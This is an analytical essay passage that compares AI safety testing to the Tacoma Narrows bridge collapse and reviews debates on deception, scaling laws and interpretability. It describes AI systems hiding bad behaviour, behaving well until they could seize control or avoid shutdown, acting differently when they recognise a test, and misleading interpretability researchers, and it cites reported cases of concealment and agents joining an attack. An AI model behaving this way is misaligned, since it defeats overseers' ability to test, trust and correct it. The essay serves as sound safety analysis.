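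Many of Yudkowsky's critics accept that there will be a first occasion on which failure would be fatal, but they stress how much people can learn beforehand. Readers of his essay on LessWrong, an online forum, quote several of these critics. Paul Christiano expects "a lot of feedback about what works" from experiments, and Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith thinks people might learn from catching AI systems that attempt to take over.

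Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn something from earlier systems, but not that they can learn enough. As one reader points out, the dispute is therefore about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones, and the essay gives no way to estimate this. Historical examples cannot provide an estimate either. Yudkowsky says that space probes succeed more often than not, so a project with only one attempt is far from hopeless when engineers understand the mechanism. He thinks AI developers understand their systems about as well as alchemists understood chemistry. If he underestimates their understanding, his conclusion is much weaker.

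Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, makes a less sweeping case. Engineers can crash a car on purpose, and the result is a fairly good guide to a real crash. He thinks AI tests may be less reliable for several reasons:

- An AI system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping for years.
- It may behave well while people are in control and differently once it could take control. King Lear's daughters flattered him until he had given up his kingdom.
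- Researchers may have to work with systems too simple to show the behaviour that matters, like doctors who can experiment only on mice.
- Systems far more capable than people may be so unfamiliar that experience is little help. Karnofsky compares this with preparing to meet extraterrestrials.

When Karnofsky wrote, researchers had few systems to study that seemed to deceive their supervisors, but he expected this shortage to be temporary. By 2026 they had several, including GPT-5.6 Sol, whose concealment was clumsy enough for OpenAI to catch.

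The King Lear problem is the closest parallel to flutter, in which the same air that steadies a bridge deck in a light wind drives its twisting in a stronger one. An AI system might behave well because that is its best way to avoid being shut down. The same aim could lead it to resist people once it could stop them from shutting it down. The more consistently it pursued that aim, the better its test results would be. This is still a hypothesis, and testing it directly would be extremely dangerous.

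### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to prepare to limit the damage from failures they cannot foresee. They call this resilience. They consider deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect advances in AI to help detect it. But they would place most defences outside the AI system. To stop fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely on email filters, browser protections and staff training, because a model asked to write a persuasive message has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud.

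Nielsen describes fire safety in similar terms. People use safer materials, follow building codes and install detectors rather than trying to make matches that can't start a fire. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

Resilience is a sensible response to an unmodelled failure mode, because a defence can work even if nobody predicted the failure. But it has to work faster than the failure develops. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay frames the whole dispute as a comparison between how fast a system goes off course and how fast people can correct it. The deflectors for the Tacoma bridge would have taken 45 days to fit, and the first large section fell an hour after the deck began to twist. Nielsen worries about a similar mismatch, because defences often depend on slow-moving institutions while AI could greatly speed up the discovery of new threats.

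After the Tacoma Narrows collapse, people could investigate and build another bridge. The resilience approach assumes the same will be true after the worst AI failure. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this assumption by calling catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty.

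Many of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers, would be useful whichever side is right. They also favour competition among developers and wide access to powerful models, so that defenders can use them and no single failure affects everyone. They acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. Policymakers therefore cannot avoid the disagreement by adopting everything both sides recommend.

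### Whether scaling laws can replace similarity

Developers can already predict some properties of a large model from small ones. A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of many training runs, often of the form

L = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, C is the computing power used to train it, and L₀ is the error that no amount of computing would remove. The developer finds L₀, a and b from small models. If b is 0.05, a thousandfold increase in computing power reduces the removable part of the error by about 29%, since 1,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.71.

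This is real extrapolation, and it weakens any claim that developers know nothing about models they have not yet trained. But the law predicts only the average error. Suppose that average is 2 units, and a larger model has acquired an odd behaviour that adds 10 units of error on one piece of text in a million. The average rises by 0.00001, too little to notice on the curve.

Bridge engineers of the 1930s also had an excellent scaling law, the square law for wind pressure. They could measure the pressure at 20 mph and accurately predict it at 120 mph, but they could not have learned anything from that prediction about whether a bridge would twist.

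Scale-model tests work for bridges because engineers know from the equation of motion which numbers must match between the model and the bridge. For AI, the quantities to match might include capability, task length, tool access and the number of agents. Nobody has shown that matching certain ratios of these in an evaluation will predict how a system behaves at a larger scale.

Even with such a rule, someone would have to decide how large the margin should be. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper mainly about military AI, that governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable and that developers have set their own standards instead. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 1 a year per 10,000 people. Engineers can test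 a design against a specific limit like that, even if people dispute the figure.

### A system that can recognise a test

The comparison with bridges makes the AI problem look easier than it is in one respect, because an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. The wind and the Tacoma deck would have behaved the same way if Farquharson had not been there filming.

Karnofsky uses Volkswagen's cars as an example of a product that did behave differently when tested. The company programmed engines to turn on their emission controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars released up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars in ordinary driving and by working out how the software recognised a test. Road-testing a powerful AI system in the same way would mean giving it a real opportunity to take control, which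 nobody should do. Working out how the system recognises a test may also be difficult if researchers do not understand how it works internally.

If an AI system behaves differently when it takes a situation to be a test, then a test can match real use only if the tester also fools the system into taking it for real use. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 suggest that recognising a test already affects some of the model's choices.

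### Whether safety needs mechanistic interpretability

Some people also conclude that if behaviour in tests is not enough, researchers must be able to explain what happens inside the system. Mechanistic interpretability attempts this by analysing a neural network's internal parts and their connections. Chris Olah and colleagues have described an ambitious version called enumerative safety, in which researchers would list every feature of a network (a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to some concept) and check that none serves a dangerous purpose. A complete list might support a claim about untested conditions, which no sample of behaviour can do.

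Bridges offer some support for this, since engineers who know how wind makes a deck oscillate can tell when a change, such as the barriers on the Humen Bridge, makes an earlier test unreliable. For a similar reason, Karnofsky hopes interpretability could detect deception. He warns that a system might arrange its own internals to mislead investigators, but thinks this would be quite a bit harder than behaving deceptively.

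The Castle Bravo nuclear test is a better example than Tacoma of why microscopic understanding matters, because its designers misjudged how lithium nuclei would react.

At Tacoma, such knowledge would have been of little use. From a complete list of the deck's plates, rivets and hangers, engineers could have calculated its mass, stiffness and natural frequencies, but not the force of the air on the deck as it moved, because that force is not a property of any part. Engineers learned to predict flutter by measuring that force on models, decades before the computationally demanding simulation of 2022. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes that Mars Observer's designers knew the relevant laws of physics almost exactly, yet the assembled spacecraft still surprised them.

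Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue against explaining AI systems from the bottom up. They write that the approach has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort, and blame "a flawed foundational assumption". They contrast Google DeepMind, which decided in March 2025 to give such work a lower priority, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped in an essay the following month for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

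*The limited upside of interpretability* gives a more general reason for doubt. There may be no shortcut for predicting how a complex agent will interact with its environment. If so, the most efficient method is to run the agent there and watch what happens. The essay suggests that coarse models are more likely than detailed ones to make predictions that hold in new conditions, though those predictions would be limited.

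The field's progress is also in dispute. Researchers had early success in identifying a feature for "God" in an artificially simple network of 512 neurons, but *The Story So Far* reports that results were no longer this clear by 2024–2025. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) acknowledges that several of the field's foundational problems remain unsolved. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that the number of success stories is rising fast. Further progress could answer the complaint that the method does not work yet, but the objection from Tacoma would apply even to a complete list of features. For example, a list of the features in each agent would not have predicted how many joined the attack on Hugging Face, because that also depended on how the agents affected one another.

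Researchers can study the inside of a system without explaining it from its smallest parts. Engineers predict flutter from structural properties such as damping and natural frequency, which belong to the deck as a whole and can be measured without listing its rivets. Amodei's comparison with MRI is similar, since a scan shows organs and tissues rather than molecules. Anthropic's measure of whether a model treats a situation as a test also relies on reading some of the model's internal states without accounting for every feature. Tacoma supports this kind of measurement more strongly than a complete inventory of parts, provided that researchers also measure how the system and its surroundings affect each other. But the bridge is not evidence of the scale at which dangerous behaviour would arise in an AI system, and coarse measurements could miss a cause in a small part of the network.
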